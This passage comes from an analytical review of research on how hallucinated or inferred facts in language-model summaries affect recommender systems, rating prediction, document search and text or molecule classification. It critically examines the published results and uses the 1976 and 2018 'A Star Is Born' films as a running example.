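Real choices also made the recommendations more accurate. The researchers measured recall, the share of a user's actual later choices that the system recommended. On MovieLens-1M, A-LLMRec's recall fell by up to 6 percent over the five periods when the system learned only from its own recommendations and rose by 24 percent when half of the new items were real choices.

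## What inferred facts do to recommendation and rating prediction

A recommender is a program that predicts which items a user will choose or how highly the user will rate them. Many recommenders learn only from behavior, such as which films the same people watched. That works badly for a new film with few viewers or a new user with few ratings, so developers also use text. If the text is a generated summary, any facts the language model added can also influence the prediction.

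### From summary to prediction

First, a language model summarizes a user's reviews or describes an item. A second program, called an encoder, then converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, a predictor compares the item's numbers with another list that represents the user. In a simple version, the predicted score for user $u$ and item $i$ is

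$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sum_k u_k v_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the $k$-th numbers in the two lists. If a summary mentions Lady Gaga, the film's numbers move closer to those of other texts that mention her, whether or not she is in the film.

A correct cast list can help because it links films that share an actor, and many viewers follow particular actors. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, gave models a user's viewing history and had them pick the director or cast of the film the user watched next. Accuracy was about 78 percent across these and similar tests on film genres and product brands.

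The damage from a wrong cast list is easiest to see in a system that stores links between films explicitly. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, built such a system to simulate people using a recommender. It measures how similar films $x$ and $y$ are by counting the paths between them, such as a path from one film to an actor and on to another film:

$$s_{x,y} = \frac{2\,n_{xy}}{n_{xx} + n_{yy}}.$$

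Here $n_{xy}$ is the number of paths from $x$ to $y$, and $n_{xx}$ and $n_{yy}$ are the numbers of paths from each film back to itself. Suppose a database lists two leads for every film, so $n_{xx}$ and $n_{yy}$ are both 2. The 1976 *A Star Is Born* shares Barbra Streisand with *The Way We Were*, which gives a similarity of $2 \times 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5$. It shares no lead with *House of Gucci*, which stars Lady Gaga, so that similarity is 0. If a developer filled in the database from a summary that gave the 1976 film the cast of the 2018 version, the film would lose its true link to *The Way We Were* and gain a false one to *House of Gucci*, and the two values would swap. SimUSER takes its links from existing datasets, so it avoids this error.

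Even a correct cast list may not be worth generating, because a film site normally knows which film a review is attached to and can look up the cast in its own catalog. Developers sometimes rely on a model's memory anyway. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 to summarize each of about 87,000 films from its title alone. The prompt asked for the director, main cast, plot and critical reception, and the summaries became the item descriptions in a recommender that responds to written requests. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system increased their satisfaction and sense of control. The study evaluated the system as a whole, so its results don't show how many of the cast lists were right. A collection that large must include many obscure films, and models recall facts about those poorly.

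### What enriched descriptions add

*LLM-Rec* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of such enrichment. It used GPT-3 and Llama-2-7b to expand short descriptions of films and of recipes that people had posted online. One film description said that Marty McFly must travel back in time to save his future family, but did not give the title. GPT-3 added no title when prompted to paraphrase the description, but when prompted for what else to say to recommend the film, it called the film a must-have for fans of *Back to the Future*. McFly's name makes the series easy to recognize, but it doesn't identify the particular film, because he appears in all three.

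GPT-3 also added details to the recipes. One recipe's author had described it only as an elegant, beautiful and delicious dessert found online, but GPT-3 wrote that it was easy to make and needed no special ingredients.

To measure the effect on recommendations, the researchers mixed items that users had chosen with 1,000 that they had not, and had a simple neural network rank them. They scored the top ten with NDCG, which adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ points for each chosen item in position $r$ and divides the total by the highest possible total. A chosen item adds 1 point in first place and 0.5 in third.

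| Text given to the recommender | Films | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.364 | 0.058 |
| Original plus text from Llama-2-7b | 0.387 (+6.2%) | 0.063 (+9.0%) |
| Original plus text from GPT-3 | 0.395 (+8.5%) | 0.071 (+21.7%) |

The enriched text clearly helped, but added facts may explain only a small part of the gain. GPT-3's plain paraphrases, which were supposed to add no information, scored 0.375 on films, about a third of the way from the original descriptions' score to the best result. The method of combining the texts also mattered. Joining all the recipe texts before encoding them gave a score of 0.059, while encoding each text separately and then joining the embeddings gave 0.071 with the same added facts.

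Lyu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the additions when they masked every word in the recommendation text that did not appear in the paraphrase. The score fell from 0.3777 to 0.3769 on films and from 0.0646 to 0.0611 on recipes. The recipe drop is about 5 percent (the paper prints 0.52 percent, which doesn't match its scores). Both drops are smaller than the typical variation between the five data splits. The masked words also included praise such as "must-watch", so even a clear drop would not have shown that titles or names were responsible.

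In another variant, the researchers added only words related to users' preferences, such as genres, to the paraphrases. This scored 0.382 on films, slightly better than the full recommendation text. Broad labels may therefore have been more useful than specific facts, but none of the tests compared true additions with false ones.

The recipe results offer some evidence that specific facts can do harm. Lyu and colleagues also tested KAR, an earlier method that asks a model for factual knowledge about each item. On recipes, KAR scored 0.0525, below the 0.0580 for the original descriptions alone. For a basic meatloaf whose author had mentioned salsa as a topping, the model supplied a full ingredient list, including green pepper and Worcestershire sauce. The researchers point out that such a list might suit most meatloaf recipes and still be entirely wrong for this one. This evidence is weak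 because the difference in scores is only about as large as the variation between splits, and KAR differs from the simple recommender in other ways. On films, KAR improved on the original descriptions, and giving it the correct genres raised its score only from 0.382 to 0.385.

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes later methods that also add generated text to item descriptions. Results on the film dataset, MovieLens-1M, need particular caution because the dataset is public and models may have memorized parts of it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates of 81 percent for GPT-4 and 13 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) reports that models that had memorized more of the dataset tended to make better recommendations on it.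 These figures don't cover the older models in LLM-Rec, but memorization is another reason why text from a model's memory could look more useful on MovieLens than it would elsewhere.

### Whether some hallucination lowers prediction error

Nie and Sun (2025), in *HADSF*, make the stronger claim that predictions can be better with moderate hallucination than with very little. They used 2,926,350 reviews: about 400,000 of musical instruments and 1 million of industrial and scientific products from Amazon, and 1.5 million of restaurants from Yelp.

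The method first uses a model to list the *aspects*, or qualities, that reviewers comment on in a sample of the reviews. Software then merges near-duplicates such as "ambiance" and "atmosphere". Lists of 10 or 15 aspects worked best. For each review, a model then records the aspects mentioned, the reviewer's opinion of each, and whether that opinion is positive or negative. For example, one reviewer wrote that an instrument "sang beautifully and had a nice feeling". Llama 3.1 8B recorded "sang beautifully" as a positive opinion of the sound quality and "had a nice feeling" as a positive opinion of the design. Three existing programs, EFM, ANR and TGNN, used this information to predict star ratings.

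Nie and Sun measured hallucination in two ways. The *Aspect Drift Rate* (ADR) is the average share of a review's extracted aspects that are not on the list:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{|\{a \in s : a \notin A^*\}|}{|s|}.$$

$A^*$ is the list of aspects, $S$ is the collection of extractions, and $s$ is the extraction from one review. The *Opinion Fidelity Rate* (OFR) measures how closely each extracted opinion $o$ matches some passage $r'$ of the review:

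$$\text{OFR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{o \in s}\max_{r'}\cos\big(\psi(o), \psi(r')\big).$$

Here $\psi$ averages the embeddings of a phrase's tokens, and the cosine has a maximum of 1, reached when two averages point in the same direction. The passage's length must be within two tokens of the opinion's, and an opinion copied word for word scores 1. A higher drift rate counts as more hallucination, and a higher fidelity rate counts as less.

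Neither rate measures how often a model invents facts. If a model had filed "had a nice feeling" under "comfort" and that aspect wasn't on the list, the result would count as drift, even though the review arguably supports it. Filing the phrase under "design" doesn't count as drift, although the reviewer may have meant how the instrument felt to play. Even an invented opinion gets partial credit in the fidelity rate, because some passage of the review will usually resemble it a little.

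Nie and Sun compared ten models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The table gives results for six of them on musical instruments. The last three columns show the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings.

| Model | Drift (ADR) | Fidelity (OFR) | EFM error | ANR error | TGNN error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.115 | 0.912 | 1.364 | 1.235 | 1.096 |
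| Llama 70B | 0.067 | 0.985 | 1.365 | 1.233 | 1.143 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.078 | 0.920 | 1.363 | 1.242 | 1.134 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.032 | 0.915 | 1.377 | 1.227 | 1.129 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.007 | 0.967 | 1.396 | 1.277 | 1.148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 0.012 | 0.929 | 1.422 | 1.261 | 1.160 |

Some of the results fit the claim. Qwen2.5 32B drifted least on musical instruments and restaurants, and second least on industrial products. Yet its error was higher than the 14B model's in all nine combinations of dataset and predictor, and higher than the 7B model's in eight of them.

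The other part of the claim, that too much hallucination makes predictions worse, fits the results poorly. Llama 8B drifted most on both Amazon datasets, by 11.5 percent on musical instruments and 16.1 percent on industrial products. But it had the lowest error of all ten models with TGNN on musical instruments and with ANR on industrial products. Very high fidelity did not visibly hurt predictions either. Llama 70B's opinions matched the reviews at rates above 0.98 on every dataset, and its error was among the five lowest in all nine combinations.

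The link between low drift and high error also depends heavily on two models that DeepSeek had trained on samples of step-by-step reasoning. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between drift and error is negative in eight of the nine combinations, so models with less drift tended to predict worse. Without those two, the correlation is positive in six of the nine. Their training may have made them worse at this task for reasons unrelated to drift. The other models differ in size and family as well as drift, so the comparison cannot show which of these affected the error.

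Many of the differences are also tiny. On Yelp, ANR's error ranged only from 1.3956 to 1.4043 across the ten models. Their square roots give typical errors of 1.181 and 1.185 stars.

Nie and Sun suggest that moderate hallucination helps because it reflects useful abstraction and paraphrase. But a sound paraphrase is faithful to the review, so this explanation gives no reason to think invented details help. Their own comparisons suggest the opposite, since restricting the model to a fixed list of aspects gave lower error than unrestricted extraction. When they tried different prompts with the same models, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced drift but often made the opinions less faithful, so one of the two hallucination rates can fall while the other rises. A direct test would be to insert unsupported opinions into one fixed set of extractions, retrain the predictor and compare the errors.

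### Why rating error is a weak test of truth

Even that test might miss false details, because some predictors use the text so little that many false summaries might not visibly raise their error. In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed reviews from Amazon datasets or shuffled them among users and products, leaving the ratings unchanged. One of their systems trained a small Llama model to predict ratings from past ratings and one-sentence summaries of reviews. Its accuracy hardly changed when all the reviews were shuffled. RGCL, which represents users and products as a network, was also almost unaffected.

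The text had a larger effect on a Llama model with 3 billion weights that predicted ratings directly from the reviews in its prompt, without training on the task. On video games, its average error rose from 0.84 to 1.02 stars when Tan and colleagues shuffled all the reviews. Removing the reviews generally made the model slightly more accurate. Wrong text was therefore worse than no text, which supports leaving out a detail when its truth is in doubt. But shuffling is a much bigger change than adding one wrong actor, so we can't infer much about a typical summary from the size of the effect.

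Hu also tested models with noisy and fake user profiles and found them generally robust, except in tasks that involved images. The models may have recognized the bad information, or they may not have been using much of the profiles.

Another weakness of average error is that cautious guesses can keep it low. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that simulated users without profiles tended to give neutral ratings. Their average error was low, but they did not reproduce the spread of real people's ratings. Simulated users with profiles expressed stronger likes and dislikes, and their ratings were distributed more realistically, though they sometimes made larger errors on individual items.

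### Profiles in place of histories

Profiles can also replace the record of what a user bought or watched. In *Beyond Utility*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write a profile of each user from the titles in the user's history. In one example, the model turned a list of beauty products into a description of a health-conscious cosmetics enthusiast who loves creativity. Those traits are inferences, and *EchoTrace* found that most occupations a model inferred from viewing histories were wrong.

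The researchers tested the model on 1,000 users from each of four datasets. For each user, the model ranked 20 items, one of which the user had chosen. The table gives the percentage of users for whom that item appeared in the top five. Random ranking would score 25 percent.

| Dataset | History | Profile only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 51.6 | 49.1 | −2.5 |
| Sports products | 57.5 | 58.2 | +0.7 |
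| Films (MovieLens-1M) | 67.4 | 65.1 | −2.3 |
| Music artists (LastFM) | 87.3 | 76.5 | −10.8 |

With 1,000 users, differences of two or three points could be chance, but the loss on music is far too large to be. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model has more information about particular films and artists than about particular beauty or sports products. When a profile replaces a list of singers with a general description of someone's taste, it loses names the model could have used.

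The comparison doesn't measure the harm from false traits, because writing a profile both adds inferences and removes titles. On beauty products, the model did better with the profile and the history together than with the history alone, so the profile probably organized the information usefully or added something of value. Keeping the history also gives the recommender other evidence about the user when a statement in the profile is false.

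The music results suggest that a model's background knowledge can help. Several language models beat the best conventional recommender on that dataset, although conventional recommenders generally did better on the other three. When the researchers withheld users' histories, the language models scored about 25 percent on beauty and sports products but well above that on films and music. With no information about the users, they must have relied on general knowledge, such as which films and artists are popular.

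### Items the model does not know

General knowledge helps less when a model has never learned about an item. Bougie and Watanabe tested this by having GPT-4o-mini simulate users, each based on a real person's past ratings. They asked the model to assign each film to one of 18 genres and kept only the films it got wrong, assuming it did not know them. The simulated users then rated those films. Prediction error rose for every method tested, but least for SimUSER.

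Bougie and Watanabe credit SimUSER's database of links between films, people and ratings with helping the model rate films it doesn't know. The system finds similar films in the database and adds their titles and ratings to the prompt, so the model can base its rating on recorded facts instead of a guess.

The genre test is a rough way to identify films the model doesn't know. A model can correctly guess a common genre such as drama without knowing the film, and it can fail on a film it knows if the film mixes genres. Ratings may also be harder to predict for films that are hard to classify, so the rise in error may not come entirely from missing knowledge. The experiment also did not record which false facts, if any, the model relied on.

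Language models have also learned much more about some kinds of product than others. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for recommendations and checked whether the items were in the relevant catalog. The share of missing items was 0.6 to 2.7 percent for films on MovieLens, 12 to 39 percent for businesses on Yelp, and 49 to 61 percent for toys on Amazon. Some missing items may exist outside the catalog, and the rates can change tenfold depending on how titles are matched. Still, the gap is so wide that a method using facts recalled by the model could fail for toys even if it works well for films.

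Each model's stated confidence was nearly the same for every catalog, so it did little to indicate when the model was likely to be wrong. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to insufficient or outdated knowledge and describes two common remedies, retrieving current information about items and training the model further on data from the domain. *Filling the Gaps* (2026) uses retrieval selectively. It scores a model's knowledge of each item in advance, then adds a description and some related items to the prompt only where the score is low. This also keeps prompts shorter than describing every item would. But the method works only if the system has already identified the item.

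## What inferred facts do to search and classification

A search engine looks up documents in an index, a record of which documents contain which words. Suppose a film site indexes summaries instead of full reviews. A review of the 1976 *A Star Is Born* names no actors, but its summary names Lady Gaga. A search for "Lady Gaga" now returns a review of a film she isn't in. A search for "Barbra Streisand" doesn't return the review, but it wouldn't have done so if the site had indexed the full text either.

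An invented name harms search more than most invented words do, because search engines give rare words more weight. A common formula gives a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ documents a weight of $\ln(N/n)$. In a million reviews, "film" might appear in 600,000 and "Gaga" in 2,000. Their weights would be about 0.5 and 6.2, so "Gaga" would count about twelve times as much.

Many search engines also compare embeddings, as recommenders do. The false name matters less in this comparison, because the rest of the summary also affects the embedding. Someone who searches for a film about a drunken singer and the woman he discovers could find the review even though its summary names the wrong cast.

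### Searching with an invented answer

One search method deliberately relies on this tolerance for false details. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, called it HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. A question and a passage that answers it can look quite different, so comparing their embeddings works poorly unless the encoder has learned from many pairs of questions and relevant documents. HyDE avoids the problem by having a language model write a passage that answers the question. It then searches for real documents that resemble the passage. If $q$ is the question, $\hat{d}_1, \dots, \hat{d}_N$ are the generated passages and $f$ is the encoder, the system searches with the average

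$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[f(q) + \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat{d}_k)\right].$$

If someone asks in which film a drunken rock singer discovers a young woman, the model might write a passage about Lady Gaga and Bradley Cooper. Most of the passage would still be about singing, drinking and fame, so its embedding should also be close to those of reviews of the 1976 film. Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to work as a "lossy compressor" that keeps the general subject and loses the invented details.

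Averaging several passages could also help, because errors that differ between passages partly cancel out, although an error that appears in every passage remains. The method also assumes that the question is unambiguous, which isn't true when it describes a plot shared by several films.

On a set of web searches from 2019, HyDE raised the ranking score NDCG, here on a scale of 0 to 100, from 44.5 to 61.3. BM25, a standard word-matching method, scored 50.6. The passages came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Passages from models with 11 and 52 billion weights gave scores of 48.9 and 53.8. With an encoder already trained on search data, the two smaller models' passages slightly lowered the score, from 62.1 to 60.2 and 61.4, while InstructGPT's raised it to 67.4. These experiments compared whole systems, so they don't show whether the encoder discarded the false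 details.

A later comparison was less favorable to HyDE. In *PAIRS*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a model answer six sets of questions using documents from different search methods. Its answers exactly matched a correct one 33.7 percent of the time with ordinary search and 32.5 percent with HyDE. HyDE did better on three sets, including general trivia, but exact matches fell from 29.2 to 23.5 percent on a set whose questions combine facts from several articles. A wrong guess could be especially harmful on such questions. If a question asks where a film's director was born and the generated passage names the wrong director, the search may find articles about the wrong person.

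### Passages that contain the right answer

HyDE's passages may work mainly because much of their content is true. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, using three collections of fact-checking claims with evidence that people had already identified. Seven models wrote passages for HyDE and for Query2doc, a similar method that adds the generated text to the query. The researchers called a claim "matched" if the evidence entailed at least one sentence in the passage, not counting sentences that merely repeated the claim.

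GPT-4o-mini's HyDE passages matched 83.5 percent of claims in FEVER, which draws its evidence from Wikipedia, and 59.1 percent in SciFact, which uses abstracts of scientific papers. The table shows the percentage of evidence that appeared in the top five search results.

| Search method and claims | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
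| HyDE, matched claims | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| HyDE, unmatched claims | 23.4 | 50.8 |

Yoon and colleagues concluded that methods such as HyDE help, on average, only when the model can already state the evidence. They suspect "knowledge leakage", meaning that the models' training data included the benchmarks' source documents. Such leakage would make HyDE look more useful than it is for new or obscure topics. But a correctly recalled answer would still help the person searching.

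The comparison is incomplete because the figures for ordinary search cover all claims, and the unmatched claims may be harder for any method. If ordinary search found only 20 percent of the evidence for the unmatched FEVER claims, HyDE would have helped with those as well. Running both methods on the same unmatched claims would show whether it did.

Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the terms that these methods add without support from any relevant document. HyDE added about 87 terms per query, 57 of them unsupported, and Query2doc added 43, 28 of them unsupported. The researchers' own method, SAFE-QE, keeps only terms that appear in, or closely match, the top results of an initial search. It added 10 terms per query, 4 of them unsupported.

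Across four collections, SAFE-QE ranked documents about as well as HyDE, with NDCG scores of 0.403 and 0.399 on a scale of 0 to 1. HyDE's many unsupported terms therefore gave it no visible advantage. However, searching with the original query alone scored 0.410, so neither method produced an overall gain that unsupported terms could explain.

Adding terms helped BM25. The published scores, averaged over six collections, rose from 0.469 with the original query to 0.543 with Query2doc and 0.509 with SAFE-QE. SAFE-QE, the more selective method, achieved about half of Query2doc's gain. It also added fewer supported terms, about 6 per query compared with 15, so the rest of Query2doc's gain may have come from true terms, false ones or both. With SPLADE, a stronger search method, all three ways of adding terms made the ranking worse on five of the six collections.

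### Invented text in a search index

HyDE uses each invented passage for one search and then discards it, whereas a summary in an index affects every later search. Doc2Query is a closer parallel. It has a model predict questions that a document might answer and adds them to the document before indexing. A search can then find the document even if the searcher and the author use different words.

Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald (2023) noticed in *Doc2Query--* that many of the predicted questions had no answer in the document. One passage describes barley as one of the first cultivated grains but doesn't mention where people first grew it. The model still predicted questions about where barley originated, so anyone who searched for that could get a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

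The researchers used a second model to score how relevant each question was to its passage, and kept only the highest-scoring 30 percent of questions across the whole collection. To measure search quality, they scored each search as 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so second place scored 0.5. A search with no relevant result in the top ten scored 0. They then averaged the scores over 6,980 searches.

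| Indexed text | Search quality | Index size | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 0.185 | 0.71 GB | 5 ms |
| Passages with 80 predicted questions each | 0.279 | 1.41 GB | 30 ms |
| Passages with the best 30% of the questions | 0.323 | 0.95 GB | 23 ms |

The unfiltered questions already helped a great deal. Removing most of them improved search quality by a further 16 percent and made the index a third smaller. The improvement was similar on a second large set of searches. On two sets with about 50 searches each, the differences could have been due to chance.

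Gospodinov and colleagues also tried filtering the questions by the probability the first model had assigned them, but this didn't work. As with facts about obscure films, the model's confidence was a poor guide.

The filter measured relevance, not whether the passage supported the question, so some of the improvement may have come from removing questions that were merely vague. A relevance filter could also accept a plausible guess. It might score "reviews of the 2018 *A Star Is Born*" highly for the unnamed review because the plot fits well.

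### What a spoiler detector needs to know about a film

Outside knowledge can also help programs that classify texts, such as spoiler detectors, which flag reviews that give away a film's plot. "Gaga wins a Grammy" could be news about the singer or a plot point about the character she plays in the 2018 film. If a program has data showing that she stars in the film under review, it can at least account for the second reading.

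*Detecting Spoilers in Movie Reviews with External Movie Knowledge and User Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes MVSD, a detector that uses external information about films. It represents reviews, reviewers, films, actors and directors as a network and passes information along the links between them. In one example, a reviewer of a Harry Potter film complains that the new director changed the school. Three other programs wrongly flagged the review as a spoiler, but MVSD did not. The researchers attribute this to its information about the film, since a director's decisions reveal nothing about the plot.

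The spoiler detector, MVSD, scored 65.1 out of 100 on a public collection of 573,913 reviews. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of spoilers caught with the share of flagged reviews that were spoilers. MVSD's score fell to 61.7 without the network of film facts and to 47.2 without the network of reviewers. Knowing who wrote a review was therefore much more useful than having facts about the film, partly because some people post spoilers habitually.

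MVSD's facts came from the film site IMDb, which already recorded the film each review was about, so the program didn't have to infer the film or recall its cast. Deleting some of the links between films and facts lowered the score only slightly. The researchers did not test false links, such as one between Lady Gaga and the 1976 film.

A later detector, *MMoE* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), did better on the same collection without links to actors, scoring 71.2. It used reviewers' past posts, plot synopses and data such as vote counts. A cast list can therefore help a spoiler detector but isn't essential.

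Facts that a model adds to a summary could even create a spoiler. The review of *A Star Is Born* reveals that the singer's career falls apart, but not that he dies. If the model adds his death from its training data, a detector that reads only the summary could wrongly flag the reviewer for revealing it.

### Molecule descriptions that raised prediction scores

Some researchers argue that false text can improve classification. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The models received each molecule as a SMILES string, a text notation for its structure. In some tests, they also received a description that one of the seven models had written from the string.

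The descriptions were only 7 to 21 percent consistent, by an automatic measure, with reference texts from MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules. MolT5 can also make mistakes, so a description that disagrees with it isn't necessarily false. The descriptions probably contained both true and false statements.

The researchers measured predictions by ROC-AUC. This is the probability, as a percentage, that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen molecule with the property than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 50%. The next table shows the average change in ROC-AUC across the seven prediction models and five datasets, calculated from the published results.

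| Source of the description | Change from using the string alone (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.6 |
| ChemLLM | +1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | −1.7 |
| PubChem, a chemical database | +7.8 |

Accurate facts from PubChem helped nearly twice as much as the best generated descriptions, although the database covered only 88 percent of the molecules. The effect of generated descriptions also varied greatly depending on which model made the predictions. With Llama 3's descriptions, Llama 3.1 gained 15.8 points while GPT-3.5 lost 8.2. Llama 3 did worse with descriptions from every model, including its own.

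Sorting the predicting models by their scores without a description reveals a pattern.

| Predicting model | String alone | Average with generated descriptions | With PubChem facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 54.1 | 64.1 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 44.1 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| ChemLLM 7B | 46.3 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 65.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.6 | 53.1 | 62.3 |
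| Llama 3 8B | 61.2 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The four models that started below 50 improved on average, and the three that started above 50 got worse. With generated descriptions, all seven averaged between 47 and 55, close to chance. Text with no useful information could have a similar effect, because random changes to a model's answers tend to pull its score toward chance.

The arithmetic is simplest for accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If a model answers a share $a$ correctly and added text reverses a random share $r$ of all its answers, its new accuracy is

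$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = a + r(1-2a).$$

Reversing a fifth of a model's answers raises its accuracy to 44 percent if it started at 40 percent, but lowers it to 56 percent if it started at 60 percent.

GPT-4o's descriptions raised Ministral's score from 56.6 to 59.4, further above chance, which random changes can't explain. Perhaps the descriptions contained some true chemistry. But the tests were small. One dataset had only 148 test molecules, 11 of them positive, and random guessing on such a set typically scores about 9 points above or below 50.

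Yuan and colleagues also examined 18,872 cases in which Falcon3-Mamba answered correctly and was more confident with a description than with any of the comparison texts. They found that 85 percent of these descriptions got the molecule's structure wrong, and suggested that such errors might help the model generalize. That percentage means little without the same figure for descriptions that did not help. If that figure were also 85 percent, the errors would have had no special benefit.

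The results for individual datasets suggest a simpler explanation, that almost any description may have made Falcon3-Mamba more likely to answer "no". If so, the share of descriptions that counted as helpful should roughly match the share of correct answers that are "no". In the HIV dataset, 96 percent of the correct answers are "no", and 78 to 92 percent of the descriptions from six of the seven models counted as helpful. In the blood–brain dataset, 16 percent of the correct answers are "no", and 16 to 27 percent of the descriptions did.

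### Gains from blank space

Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, tested whether gains from added text come from useful information. They gave seven models, with 1 to 72 billion weights, questions on medicine, law and history, as well as claims to fact-check. In each test, they followed one sentence of the background text with blank space, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, or an explanation by the same model or a stronger one. The models writing the explanations couldn't see the question.

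Blank space alone raised the smallest model's accuracy on medical questions from 21.2 to 24.7 percent. The four other kinds of text raised it to between 24.4 and 25.3 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent if each question had four options, as in the usual version of this test, so the added text seems to have raised the model from below chance to about chance.

To separate useful changes from random ones, the researchers measured how strongly a model favored the correct answer $o^*$ over its best-rated wrong answer:

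$$m = \log p(o^*) - \max_{o \neq o^*} \log p(o).$$

The model answers correctly when $m$ is positive. The researchers recorded how much each insertion changed $m$, then randomized the direction of every change 1,000 times while keeping its size. An insertion passed the test if it corrected more answers than these random changes typically did, without making unusually many correct answers wrong.

Explanations from the stronger model passed the test in 8 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the model's own explanations in 6, and blank space and plain repetition in 4 each. New information helped more often than filler, but not reliably. The largest gain on the medical questions, 9.3 points for a model with 4 billion weights, failed the test. The stronger model's explanations corrected 14.1 percent of the 4-billion-weight model's answers but made 4.7 percent wrong, more than random changes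 of the same size would have.

The test is strict, and someone who cares only about average accuracy might still welcome that gain. But people using the answers would also want to know which correct answers the added text had made wrong. The researchers did not test deliberately false explanations or models that reason before answering.

### Hallucinated captions for text and images

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared faithful and hallucinated descriptions more directly. For each text or image, a model wrote several captions from the same prompt. Three automatic detectors labeled each caption as faithful or hallucinated by vote, and their combined labels matched human labels on 84 percent of a sample of 180 captions. The researchers kept inputs that had at least one caption of each kind. Other models then answered yes-or-no questions about each input using either a faithful or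 a hallucinated caption.

On text-only tasks, which included legal reasoning, logic and finding flaws in computer code, hallucinated captions made little difference on average. Compared with faithful captions, they raised accuracy in 20 of 35 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 15, and the average change was about −0.5 points. The largest drops were on the blood–brain question that Yuan and colleagues also used, where accuracy fell by 13.8 points for OpenAI's o3 and 11.7 for DeepSeek R1 but rose by 6.7 for GPT-4o.

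On tasks with images, hallucinated captions did better in 14 of 16 combinations. Most of the gain came from two tasks, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones and telling two tomato diseases apart. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 17.2 points on the tomato leaves, and Qwen-VL-Max gained 16.9 on the skin lesions. On general questions about photographs, the changes ranged from −2.0 to +2.9 points.

He and colleagues suggest that a speculative caption gives the model a useful idea when an image is unclear. In one case, a caption mentioned blood vessels that the image did not clearly show. This led the model to consider a harmless growth, which was the correct diagnosis. When given the faithful caption, which described only an irregular shape, the model wrongly answered that the lesion was malignant.

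Some of the helpful details may also have been true. The researchers count content as hallucinated if it can't be verified, so a correct but unsupported guess about a plant's disease could count, and it wouldn't be surprising if that guess helped a model name the disease. The main comparison also leaves out the models' accuracy with no caption, so a gain could mean that the faithful captions lowered accuracy.

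The way the detectors sorted the captions mattered. When the researchers replaced the detectors with a random choice, the difference between the two groups of captions shrank to 1.2 points or less on the four tasks they tried. But the gains also depended on the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. For the tomato leaves, a gain of 14.7 points at one setting became a loss of 4.5 at a lower one. The main results used the setting with the largest gain on each of the four tasks tested this way, so they may overstate the usual effect.

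In another test, He and colleagues took cases that a model had answered correctly only with the hallucinated caption, and hid the caption words that seemed to matter. Accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 24 and 70 percent, depending on the task. They concluded that the model had relied on those words. But they had chosen cases in which a different caption had already changed the answer, so almost any edit might have changed it again. Hiding the same number of other words would show how much of the drop came from hiding the hallucinated ones.

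### Changing only the truth of a detail

None of these experiments varied only whether a statement was true. Hallucinated and faithful captions can also differ in length, detail and confidence, and a generated molecule description mixes true statements with false ones. *HADSF*'s claim that moderate hallucination improves rating predictions has the same problem.

Film reviews would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could take summaries of reviews of remakes, such as the 1976 *A Star Is Born*, and make five copies of each that differ in only one sentence. In four copies, that sentence would be the correct cast, the cast of another version of the film, the cast of an unrelated film, or neutral filler of the same length. The fifth copy would omit the sentence. Researchers would then run all five through a classifier or search engine.

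If the correct cast did better than the filler, the facts themselves would be useful. If an unrelated cast did just as well as the correct one, the gain would come from something else, such as the presence of names. The classification test should contain equal numbers of examples for each correct answer, so that a general shift toward answering "no" could not raise the score.

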